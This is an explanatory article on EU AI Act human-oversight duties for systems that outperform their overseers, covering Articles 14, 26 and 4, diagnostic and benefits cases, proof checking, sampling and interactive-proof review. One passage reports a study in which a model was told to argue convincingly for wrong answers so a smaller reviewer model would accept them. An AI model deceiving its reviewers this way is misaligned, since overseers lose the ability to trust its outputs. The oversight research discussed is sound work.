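# Legal duties of human oversight when AI systems are more capable than their overseers

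## Human oversight laws and the problem of the less capable overseer

An oversight mandate is a legal duty to ensure that people can monitor, correct or stop an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Legislators impose such duties mostly where software affects people's health, safety or rights. A program that reads medical scans or ranks job applicants will sometimes be wrong, and a person watching it may catch the mistake before it does harm. That reasoning is less convincing when the program is better at the work than the person, as is now the case in some fields.

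The main example of a human oversight mandate is the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force in August 2024. Its strictest requirements, including human oversight, apply to "high-risk" systems, which two annexes identify. Annex III lists uses in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, although not every AI system in those sectors counts as high-risk, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes. Annex I lists EU product safety laws, through which the Act covers AI in products such as medical devices and toys.

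### Whom the duty binds

The Act divides responsibility between a provider and a deployer. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines the provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. It defines the deployer as the person, company or public body that uses the system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. When a hospital buys a program that reads scans, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The overseer is the person the hospital assigns to watch the program, such as one of its clinicians. The Act has no defined term for this person.

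Article 14, in the version of July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system for as long as it is in use. The provider may build the means of oversight into the system or specify measures for the deployer to take, and these must fit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, resist automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on automated output), interpret the output, override it and stop the system safely. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, at least two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law may lift this rule for police, border, migration and asylum authorities.

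According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, support them, and suspend a system that it has reason to think presents a risk. The duties in these two articles fall on the software company and the hospital, not on the overseer personally, though a clinician who lets a wrong diagnosis through may have to answer to her employer or a medical board under other rules.

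Human oversight under Article 14 aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements cover matters such as data quality, accuracy and robustness. The overseer's job is therefore harder than it may look, because the errors that reach her are the ones that the provider's own testing did not remove.

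The Act lets the deployer choose the overseer. McClune (2026) argues in *AI's human in the loop means you* that many companies will appoint an existing employee, and that some are bringing back senior staff they let go, as contractors who supervise the software that replaced them. Her opinion column gives no figures on how often this happens. If she is right, some overseers will at least start out knowing the work well.

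### When the duties apply

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Under the original Act, they would have applied from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new dates. The legislators said they postponed the duties because technical standards and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. They did not change the wording of Article 14.

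The high-risk rules apply to a system put on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities are the exception, and their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030. So a private clinic could keep using an older diagnostic program for years without any duty under Article 14.

The amendment also lets the Commission limit specific requirements of the AI Act for Annex I products where a sector's own safety law gives equal or better protection. These limits can apply to Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, including the human oversight rules in Article 14. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. The later date applies to medical devices, among other products, as the National Law Review notes, so hospitals do not yet know exactly which oversight rules will cover diagnostic software in 2028.

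### Approving each decision, or watching with the power to intervene

"Human in the loop," the usual phrase for human oversight, covers two different roles. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes them by what would happen if the person did nothing. The role is constitutive if no decision would be made, and corrective if the decision would be made anyway but the person could have prevented or changed it.

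A small change in procedure can turn a human overseer from a gate into a switch. Suppose a program's reading of a scan enters the patient's record only after a clinician signs it. She is a gate, even if she signs everything without looking. If the reading instead enters the record after ten minutes unless she objects, she is a switch. An older, influential scale of automation treats these arrangements as adjacent steps. The computer acts if the human approves in one, and the human has a limited time to veto in the next. Baum and Laux argue that the scale hides a difference in kind, because when the human does nothing, the decision is blocked in the first arrangement and goes through in the second.

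Corrective involvement also varies in its timing. A person may watch a system live and step in, review its logs weekly and adjust its future behaviour, or set limits before it acts. One person can hold several of these roles towards the same system, as in Baum and Laux's example of a self-driving car. The driver may have to confirm each lane change, which makes her a gate for lane changes, while the car picks its own route and she can overrule it. Emergency braking happens too fast for her to intervene, but she may have been able to set its sensitivity beforehand.

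On their account, Article 14 requires the corrective role and adds conditions. An overseer in their sense is someone systematically prepared and positioned to monitor the system and intervene in order to substantially reduce the risks it creates. They concede that there is no agreed measure of "safe enough" for judging whether a reduction is substantial. A clerk who must approve every decision before it takes effect, but never reads any of them, does not meet this definition.

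Other laws use the gate. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect a person, which many lawyers read as requiring a human to take part in the decision. The article may change, because the Commission has proposed amending it. However, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reported that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to have dropped those changes. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks can begin only when the European Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. California enacted a gate for health insurance in 2024. Under Senate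 Bill 1120, only a licensed physician or another competent licensed health professional may decide that a treatment is not medically necessary, whatever software the insurer uses.

Baum and Laux think that a well-run switch under Article 14 of the AI Act may protect people better than the gate that Article 22 of the GDPR seems to require, because a rubber stamp satisfies the wording of Article 22. The difference is smaller in practice. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* recounts that regulators already insist on meaningful human involvement in Article 22 decisions, by a person with the authority to overrule the machine and the knowledge to weigh the data.

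Article 14 does not fit wholly on the corrective side either. Its rule that two people must confirm a biometric match is a gate. Its warning about automation bias mentions in particular systems that give recommendations to people who then decide, and those people are also gates. Baum and Laux accept that the same person may both take part in a decision and oversee the system behind it. They regard the combination as a risk because, although taking part keeps her familiar with the work, she may lose the distance she needs to criticise it. A doctor who uses diagnostic software will often be in this position.

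### A clinician and a better diagnostic system

Suppose a hospital assigns a clinician to oversee a program that reads scans for signs of a tumour. She has the training, the authority to overrule the program and enough time, but the program is right more often than she is.

A clinician who oversees a scan-reading program has every power listed in Article 14 of the EU AI Act. She can disregard a reading, reverse it or shut the program down, but she has difficulty knowing when to do so. For example, the program may mark a scan as clear when she sees something in it that worries her. She knows from the provider's documentation that the program outperforms clinicians like her on average, but she can't tell from this whether the scan is one of its mistakes. A biopsy would settle the question, but it may come months later, or never if she accepts the reading.

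Suppose a radiologist oversees a diagnostic program, and each reads the same 1,000 scans and answers yes or no. The program gets 50 wrong, she gets 150 wrong, and both are wrong on 10 of the scans. They disagree on 180 scans. She is right on 40 of these and the program is right on the other 140. If she overrides the program every time they disagree, she removes 40 errors and introduces 140, so the hospital ends up with 150 errors instead of 50. If she never overrides it, all 50 errors remain, and patients are no safer than they would be without her.

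She reduces errors only if she can identify the disagreements in which she is more likely than the program to be right. If she overrides it on 30 scans and is right on 20 of them, the errors fall from 50 to 40. This takes a skill other than reading scans, namely judging when her own reading deserves more trust than the program's. She will still miss the 10 scans on which both are wrong, however good that judgment is, because her reading matches the program's.

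The difficulty arises with both a gate and a switch. If the hospital requires her signature on every scan, she has to settle all 180 disagreements. If she only monitors, she may never look at most of the 40 scans on which she could have helped. If her interventions add more errors than they remove, it is doubtful that she meets Baum and Laux's definition of an overseer, which requires her to be in a position to reduce the risk. The hospital would then have no effective oversight, even though it had put a competent person in the right place.

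The gap may also widen over time. The World Economic Forum article argues that people need practice to stay competent to oversee a system, and that the system now does the work that gave them that practice. In its example, a radiologist using a very accurate program drifts by the hundredth scan from examining the image to confirming the program's answer. This is an illustration, and the article does not measure how fast such skills fade. Baum and Laux describe a subtler loss in intensive care, where a clinician works for a long time with software that warns of patients in danger. The software's predictions gradually shape her sense of what a dangerous case looks like, so even when she overrules an alert, she judges partly by the software's standards and her check is not fully independent.

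Legislators can give an overseer the power to intervene, as the World Economic Forum article observes, but they cannot guarantee that she will recognise when to use it. AI researchers call this difficulty scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work their supervisors cannot reliably evaluate unaided.

Still, much of what could go wrong in the hospital has little to do with who reads scans better. A technician may attach an image to the wrong patient's file, or a new scanner may produce pictures unlike any the provider tested. The program may suddenly flag twice as many tumours as it did last month. The clinician can notice such problems and stop the program without being the better diagnostician. But she cannot reliably look at the program's answer and tell whether it is right, which is what most people imagine when they hear that a doctor oversees the machine. If a law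 cannot sensibly demand that of her, what can it usefully require her to do?

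## The competence the law expects of an overseer

Article 14(4) of the AI Act lists five abilities for an overseer, and none of them is the ability to tell whether a particular output is right. Most of the list concerns knowledge of the system, such as how it works, what it is for and where it tends to fail. Judging an output also takes knowledge of the subject, such as medicine or benefits law. A hospital technician may know when a scan-reading program fails without being able to read a scan, and a radiologist who reads scans well may not know what the program's scores mean.

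### The five abilities in Article 14(4)

Going by the consolidated text that the European Commission publishes, the five abilities need the following knowledge.

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Knowledge of the system | Knowledge of the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, monitor it, and detect and address anomalies | Yes | Sometimes, to recognise an anomaly |
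| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | No | No |
| (c) | Correctly interpret the output | Yes | Only enough to follow the terms |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | No | Not to have the power, but to use it well |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | Only how to stop it | No |

Some of the monitoring under clause (a) requires only counting. If a program flagged 4 scans in 100 last month and 8 in 100 this month, a technician can see from the logs that something has changed. But only someone who knows anatomy will notice that a program has outlined a tumour on the wrong organ. How much the overseer has to notice herself depends on the system's design. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into a list of questions for companies, including which anomalies someone must report to the overseer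 and how she learns of them. If a technical team alerts her to an anomaly, she needs to know only what the alert means.

Clause (b) requires only that the overseer be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the system, not that she overcome it. Whether awareness of a bias helps people avoid it is a question for experiments.

Clause (c) concerns interpreting the output correctly, and it is the clause readers most easily mistake for a duty to check the answer. Suppose a program marks a spot on a scan and gives it a score of 0.7. To interpret it correctly, a clinician must know whether 0.7 is the probability of cancer, a ranking against other scans, or the program's confidence that it has drawn the spot's edges in the right place. She can interpret the score correctly even if the spot turns out to be harmless, and a surgeon who never understood the score can learn from a biopsy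 that the program was wrong.

Providers' explanations can blur this distinction. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, recommends in a non-binding guide to Article 14 that systems meet clause (c) with plain language and counterfactuals, which state what would have changed the result. For example, a clinician might learn that the program would have cleared the scan if the spot had been smaller. She could understand this without medical training, but would need that training to judge whether size is a good reason for concern.

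Clause (d) gives the overseer a power that she can hold without knowing anything. The radiologist who tripled the hospital's errors by overriding her program whenever she disagreed with it was exercising this power fully. Similarly, anyone can learn where the stop button in clause (e) is, but it is hard to know when to press it.

AESIA groups the five clauses into understanding, for (a) and (c), and autonomy, for (b), (d) and (e). In its comments on automation bias, it also says that the people who use the system must have proper training in the business process it supports, because they evaluate the output and make the final decision. It is sensible to expect such subject knowledge from a doctor who acts on a program's advice, but the agency added this requirement, which is not in the clause itself.

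### "Enabled, as appropriate and proportionate"

Two qualifiers apply to the whole list. The first is that the provider must supply the system so that overseers are "enabled" to do these five things, which is a duty about the product. If the software company documents the program's weak spots, explains its scores and builds in an override, it has met this duty even if the clinician never reads the manual. The deployer must find someone who will use these means. *Deployer obligations*, a page by the Austrian regulator RTR, describes the same division, with providers responsible for the oversight tools and deployers then required to assign competent people.

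The list also applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14(3) similarly requires oversight measures to fit the system and its setting. Either side in a dispute could use this flexibility. A software company might argue that explaining every reading is disproportionate when the program's workings are hard to explain. A regulator might answer that preventing a missed tumour justifies a great deal of expense. The text doesn't settle the argument, and technical standards may not either. Laux and a co-author (2025) expect the standards to leave many of the difficult normative questions open, so that putting the Act into practice depends on local human judgment. AESIA's December 2025 guide lists the European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight as still in progress.

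I think oversight can be ineffective even when all five abilities are in place, because the paragraph that lists them exists to implement the paragraphs before it. A company's lawyer could treat the list as a complete checklist, but I think that would be too generous to the company.

Paragraph 1 requires that people can oversee the system effectively, and paragraph 2 gives the aim of preventing or minimising risks. An overseer could have all five abilities and still add more errors than she removes, and it would be odd to call that oversight effective. On this stricter reading, however, a software company could owe the hospital a clinician who knows when the program is wrong, which no manual or interface can supply.

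### Two people for a face match

Article 14(5), by contrast, requires two people to have "separately verified and confirmed" a biometric identification, meaning that the person on camera is the person in the database. Each must form their own view, since two separate checks would be pointless if both people could simply accept the software's match score.

The legislators could ask for this because a person can try to compare two photographs without knowing how the software works, though she may not do it better than the software. The value of a second person also depends on how often the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each of them wrongly accepts 10 out of 100 false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept the same false match about once in 100. If the same lookalikes fool both of them, they will both accept close to 10 of the 100, and the second check adds little.

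The contrast in wording supports a modest reading of Article 14(4). Where the legislators wanted someone to check that an output was correct, they wrote "verified", a word that appears in none of the five clauses. It would be strange to leave such an important duty unwritten, though one could object that they assumed one person would verify outputs in every case and only needed to add a second person for facial recognition.

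### Whom the deployer may choose

Article 26(2) requires deployers to choose overseers with the "necessary" competence, training, authority and support, but the Act doesn't define these words. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) takes them to mean the technical knowledge, training and authority needed to understand how the system functions and to act when necessary. This interpretation mostly concerns knowledge of the system.

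Similarly, under Recital 91 of the EU AI Act, deployers should make sure that overseers are competent for their tasks, which means "in particular an adequate level of AI literacy, training and authority" (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 91 Definition of special responsibilities and obligations for deployers*). Recitals introduce an EU law and are not binding, but they help courts interpret its articles. Article 3(56) defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that allow people to deploy AI systems in an informed way and to be aware of their opportunities, risks and possible harms. The definition does not mention knowledge of the field in which a system is used, such as medicine, hiring or benefits law.

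A course on AI may not be enough to qualify someone to oversee a hospital's AI system. The words "in particular" make AI literacy one part of competence, and the competence that is "necessary" depends on the task. If the provider's instructions require the hospital to have someone review every flagged scan, that person must be able to read scans, but someone assigned to watch the weekly error rate may not need to. The level of subject knowledge the law requires therefore depends on the oversight measures the provider specifies, and no clause requires it to match or exceed the system's own.

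The deployer can also divide the knowledge between people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for human oversight, gives air traffic control as an example. Controllers know traffic patterns, aircraft performance, local airspace and weather, and oversee the automated tools in real time. Their supervisors follow the tools across several sectors at once and know how the systems tend to behave. Both groups may override a recommendation or disable a faulty system. A hospital could pair a radiologist with someone who tracks the program's results across all patients. Article 26(3) leaves the hospital free to organise its own resources to carry out the provider's oversight measures.

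### The weaker duty of AI literacy

Article 4, on AI literacy, covers far more people than Article 26(2). Since 2 February 2025 it has applied to providers and deployers of any AI system, high-risk or not (Data Protection Report, *AI literacy the Commission's pointers on building your programme*, 2025). The Digital Omnibus rewrote Article 4 with effect from 27 July 2026.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) compares the old text with the new. Companies previously had to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI systems for them. They must now take measures "to support the development" of AI literacy, and under a new sentence they need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The factors they must take into account, such as a person's education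 and the context in which she uses the system, are unchanged, as is the definition of AI literacy in Article 3(56).

The old duty was already weak, because it bound companies only "to their best extent". A firm that trained its staff properly would hardly have broken the law because one employee learned nothing. But the old duty did give firms a target, which the law no longer sets.

The European Parliament and Council of the EU give three reasons for the change in recital 8 of the amending law. Stakeholders had reported that a stringent duty to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy would not suit every type of provider and deployer. Data indicated that the duty created an extra compliance burden, particularly for smaller enterprises. And in the legislators' view, AI literacy should be a strategic priority for companies regardless of legal duties and possible sanctions. This last reason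 is weak, because companies that already treat literacy as a priority lose little from a duty to ensure it, and the duty mattered for the companies that do not. In exchange, the Commission and the member states must now help companies, for instance by publishing examples of how to comply.

One could argue that the change also lowers what Article 26(2) demands of an overseer. In an overview, VDE, a German technology association, explains the competence in Article 26(2) as competence "according to Art. 4", and recital 91 also relies on AI literacy. If Article 4 sets the standard for competence but no longer specifies a level, a hospital could claim that any training is enough.

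The better view is that the change to Article 4 does not affect Article 26(2). Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which copies the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, shows the same requirement of "necessary competence". The new sentence in Article 4 begins with "This obligation", so it limits only the literacy duty. The legislators' reasons also concern a rule that covered every company with a chatbot, and they have little bearing on a hospital that assigns one clinician to oversee one high-risk program. Under Recital 2 of the amending law, the changes should not reduce the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights.

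The practical effect is larger for now, because until Article 26(2) begins to apply, Article 4 is the AI Act's only general rule on what an overseer should know. When the old version was in force, the European Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers* advised that high-risk systems might need additional measures and that asking staff to read the instructions might not be enough. A hospital can now more easily argue that it has done what Article 4 requires, but it may still face other claims. *AI literacy*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, especially if harm results.

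### Tests of effective oversight

Scholars and regulators have tried to say when oversight is effective and not merely present. In a 2026 commentary on the Act, summarised in Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026), the European law professor Melanie Fink organises the requirements of Article 14 around three markers: the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. A civil servant may be formally accountable for a decision but lack the time or understanding to influence it, which Fink describes as setting the human up for failure.

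Fink's second marker is understanding of the system rather than mastery of the subject, which fits her view of what people do well. She thinks they are not very good at checking the accuracy of algorithmic outputs, but they can give the people affected a hearing, which software cannot do in the sense the law requires. She therefore wants organisations to decide in advance what the overseer is for, and to match the role to tasks that people perform well.

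*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets a more demanding standard. Its conditions for an effective overseer include access to the relevant aspects of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The paper treats these conditions as equivalent to being morally responsible and having fitting intentions. If the clinician could not have known that a reading was wrong, it's hard to hold her morally responsible for accepting it, so on this account she was not an effective overseer of that reading, however diligent she was.

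The GDPR test of meaningful human involvement, as the World Economic Forum article describes it, also requires knowledge of the subject matter, because the person must know enough to weigh the data. Those data are facts about an applicant or a patient, so knowing the software is not enough. An official who understands a scoring program thoroughly but doesn't know the rules on benefits might have all five abilities in Article 14(4) of the AI Act and still fail this test. Her agency would then be making decisions by automated means alone, even if its procedures described them differently.

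AESIA proposes testing overseers with a "forced error" mode, which produces wrong outputs on purpose. The provider builds the mode into the system, and the deployer uses it to see whether staff notice the errors. In one example, the system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose, and the doctor must spot the mistake, mark it and supply the correct dose. In another, it proposes an amount of aid that doesn't match a family's income and needs, and the official must correct it. The mode runs only in test environments, because in real use staff might act on a planted error.

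Both exercises assume the overseer knows the subject well enough to produce the right answer herself. They help catch inattention, because a doctor who approves an absurd dose in a test will probably approve one on the ward. But whoever plants an error has to know it is one, so the test shows how an overseer handles mistakes that people can recognise, and is weak evidence of how she would handle the mistakes of a system that outperforms everyone in the hospital.

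### The clinician and the caseworker

A clinician who oversees a program that reads scans better than she does can meet the requirements of Article 14(4) without matching its skill. Her knowledge of the system is still useful. If the provider's documentation shows that the program misses 1 tumour in 100 overall but 1 in 5 among patients who have had chest surgery, she can prevent harm by sending every such patient for a second examination, even if she reads no scan better than the program does. She cannot find the tumours it misses among the ordinary scans, and no clause of Article 14(4) clearly requires her to.

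By contrast, a caseworker in a benefits office decides whether to stop payments after her agency's program gives each claimant a fraud score from 0 to 100. The agency cannot avoid the high-risk rules by pointing out that she makes the decision. According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, the Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system is high-risk.

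Suppose a claimant scores 80, and the documentation shows that investigators confirmed fraud in 30 of every 100 claimants with that score. A caseworker who takes 80 to mean an 80 per cent chance of fraud has misinterpreted the output and fails clause (c). A caseworker who reads it correctly knows that investigators did not confirm fraud in the other 70, but still doesn't know whether this claimant committed fraud.

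But she can telephone the claimant, ask for bank statements and learn that a suspicious deposit was a loan from his sister, which the agency's rules do not count as income. The program is probably much better than she is at ranking 100,000 claimants by risk, but this hardly matters because her task is to establish the facts about one of them. To do that, she needs to know benefits law, which the GDPR test requires but Article 14(4) does not mention. She also needs time to make the call and a manager who will accept the result. If she had only four minutes for each file, she would fail Fink's third marker however well she knew the rules.

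The clinician has no equivalent of the telephone call. She and the program look at the same image. A biopsy would give her new evidence, but it is too invasive to order for every patient whose scan the program has cleared.

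## What it means for a system to be more capable than its overseer

The clinician and the caseworker both oversee programs that outperform them, but only the caseworker can easily find out the facts behind a particular output. The phrase "more capable than its overseer" obscures this difference because people use it for at least four conditions. In two of them, the overseer can still review the system's output: the system may be more accurate than she is on average, or it may produce answers that she could not have produced. In the other two, she cannot, because she has no way to check the answers or because the system works so fast or produces so much that she cannot read it all.

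### More accurate on average

GPQA is a multiple-choice exam with doctoral-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The World Economic Forum article on oversight reports that experts with doctorates answer about 65% of the questions correctly. The strongest version of GPT-4 scored 39% when the exam came out in late 2023, and the leading model of 2026 scores about 94%. The comparison is imperfect, according to the article. Results also differ between models. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 190 of 198 GPQA questions correctly at the first attempt, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 151.

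A model's test score, like the average accuracy in a provider's documentation, doesn't show which answers are wrong. Examiners can tell because they have an answer key, but a hospital has no answer key for tomorrow's scans. The score also doesn't show whether experts can check the model's work, because an expert who would have answered a question wrong may still be able to confirm the right answer after seeing the reasoning.

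An overseer may still be able to review a system that is more accurate than she is on average. Suppose a payroll program gets 1 payslip in 10,000 wrong, and the clerk who oversees it would get 1 in 100 wrong if she did them herself. Whenever her figure differs from the program's, she can check the timesheet and the contract to see which is wrong. She may struggle to stay alert through thousands of correct payslips, which is a separate problem.

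The radiologist who overrode her program at every disagreement had no record like a timesheet to check. With one, she could have overridden the program on the 40 scans where she was right and accepted its reading on the other 140. The hospital's errors would have fallen from 50 to 10, even though she was three times as likely as the program to misread a scan.

### Answers the overseer could not have produced

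Most people would have to search for a long time to find the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,633, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying 89 by 97. The answer is a checkable output, meaning that the overseer can test whether it is correct even if she could not have produced it.

Some mathematical proofs can be checked in the same way. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a proof so that a computer can verify every step. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least a decade, in a 249-page manuscript with Lean files. Lean lets an author mark an unproved step with the word "sorry", and Quartz (2026) reports that the files contained none. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits the company's AI system with the mathematical arguments. It says that OpenAI staff helped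 prepare the manuscripts and the Lean proofs, and that the company takes responsibility for their correctness. OpenAI can reasonably do so even if nobody on its staff could have found the arguments.

A person still has to compare the formal statement that Lean checked with the claim that the author makes in words. Lean will accept a proof that every whole number that is both even and odd is greater than a million, because no such number exists. A theorem whose conditions contradict each other less obviously would pass for the same reason and be just as worthless. The comparison takes knowledge of the subject and of Lean, but the person only has to understand what the theorem claims, and can leave checking the 249 pages of argument to the computer.

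Another kind of mismatch appeared in OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen found that the Lean code does not correspond to the proof in the accompanying paper, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The result probably stands, but the Lean check does not verify the written proof.

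The World Economic Forum article proposes judging oversight by whether the person could still do the job without the AI system. This test is too strict for a Lean proof or a pair of prime factors, because someone who could not have produced them can still check them. It is more persuasive for medical scans, because clinicians usually check the program's reading by reading the scan themselves.

### Answers the overseer cannot check

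OpenAI's next release was harder to check. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI published the manuscripts, on 372 mathematical problems, on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three of them within a day. The cause was a sign error in one proof, and OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof.

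For the rest, mathematicians have to read the argument. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he is concerned about the majority that lack a Lean proof and expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Experts can check some of this work by reading it, as they did when they found the error behind the three withdrawals, but they may be unable to follow other manuscripts. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recalls a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

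Whether an output can be checked depends on who is checking it and with what tools. In the framework of *Keeping an Eye on AI*, error detection similarly depends on how detectable the errors are and on the overseer's ability to identify them. The paper accepts that human oversight may not be possible in some settings.

Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to argue for a wrong answer to each of the 198 GPQA questions, while a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, played the reviewer. Haiku accepted 12 of the wrong answers. It accepted 18 when the researchers also told Sonnet that its reviewer was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence.

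The same reviewer did much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, where Sonnet was trying to answer correctly. Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong answers (134 of 417) and 25% of the right ones (24 of 96), so its approval was no sign that an answer was right. A stronger pair did better on the same questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, reviewing OpenAI's GPT-5.5, accepted 73% of the right answers and 37% of the wrong ones. These simulations involved no people, so they are weak evidence about human reviewers, but they suggest that a reviewer who does well on one exam may be useless on a harder one.

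An overseer may also be unable to check an answer because it concerns the future. Suppose a program predicts that a defendant will commit another crime within two years. The judge cannot test the prediction at the hearing, and more expertise would not help her, because the outcome has not happened yet. If she jails him for those two years because of the prediction, nobody will ever know whether it was right.

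Providers can sometimes make an output easier to check. For example, a program that drafts legal advice could quote the passage of the statute behind each claim so that a junior lawyer could look up every one. She would catch invented passages, but she could still miss a decisive exception if the program left it out.

### Too fast, or too much to read

Speed alone can make human review impossible, as when a self-driving car brakes in an emergency. Volume can too. Suppose a company's AI agents rewrite a program of 500,000 lines, and a careful engineer can review 500 lines an hour. She would need 1,000 hours, or 25 working weeks, and the agents would probably have changed the program again by then. Even if she could write and check any single line herself, and so passed the World Economic Forum's test, most of the code would go unread.

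Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI-generated work could overwhelm human oversight long before AI systems produce work that experts can't understand. They note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and they quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". In leading open-source AI projects, they found that the amount of code grew while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. Comments per line are a rough measure, since reviewers may have less to say about cleaner code, but the trend fits what Selsam describes.

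The two problems have appeared together in mathematics. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even going through the abstracts of OpenAI's manuscripts overwhelming, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

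An overseer who cannot read everything can read a random sample. Suppose the engineer divides the 500,000 lines into 10,000 passages of 50 lines and has 30 hours, which is enough to read 300 passages. If 1% of the passages are faulty, the chance that all 300 are sound is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So about 95% of the time she will find at least one fault and know that the program needs more work.

Now suppose that only one of the 10,000 passages is faulty. Her sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it, and she would have to read 9,500 passages to have a 95% chance of finding it. Sampling can show whether faults are common, but it is unlikely to find a rare one, even if that fault is a security hole that lets an attacker into the company's systems.

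Both calculations assume that she recognises a fault when she reads it. If 1% of passages are faulty and she notices only half of the faults she reads, she will miss every fault about 22% of the time instead of 5%. She may also read two passages that are each correct and never notice that they don't work together.

### Review as an interactive proof

Sampling can also help someone decide whether to accept a single claim she could not have worked out herself. Zhang and colleagues model this kind of review on interactive proofs, a branch of computer science in which a powerful "prover" tries to convince a weaker "verifier" that a statement is true. The verifier asks questions whose answers it can check. In their version, the prover is a language model and the verifier is a person with limited time who sometimes makes mistakes.

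The main example is a conference schedule that a language model has drawn up and described as free of conflicts. The organiser first writes a complete list of requirements, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. She then picks one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If she picks the requirement about speakers, and a speaker called Lee has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, the schedule fails the check whatever the model replies, and one failure is enough to reject it.

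The schedule must pass many checks before the person accepts it, and two probabilities determine how many. The first, q, is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check she carries out correctly. If the list has 100 requirements and the schedule breaks one, q is 99%. The second, c, is the lowest chance that she carries out a check correctly. In the worst case, a false claim passes every check she gets wrong, so its chance of passing any one check is at most 1 − c(1 − q). With q at 99% and c at 90%, this limit is 99.1%.

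The organiser keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each time a check passes, she divides the score by 99.1%, which raises it slightly. If a check fails, the score drops to zero. If she is willing to accept a false schedule 5% of the time, she approves the schedule when the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by 5%.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, under this rule, the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most the 5% the organiser chose, however cleverly the model answers. When the claim is false, the possible drop to zero offsets the small gains, so the score does not rise on average. A score that starts at 1, never goes below zero and does not rise on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The organiser doesn't have to trust the model for this guarantee to hold, but she does have to know q and c.

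The paper also proves a lower bound on the chance of accepting a true claim. A true claim is sure to survive a round if the model gives an adequate answer and the person checks it correctly, so this chance is at least the product of these probabilities over all the rounds. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to get through, but it also gives the person another chance to reject a true one by mistake.

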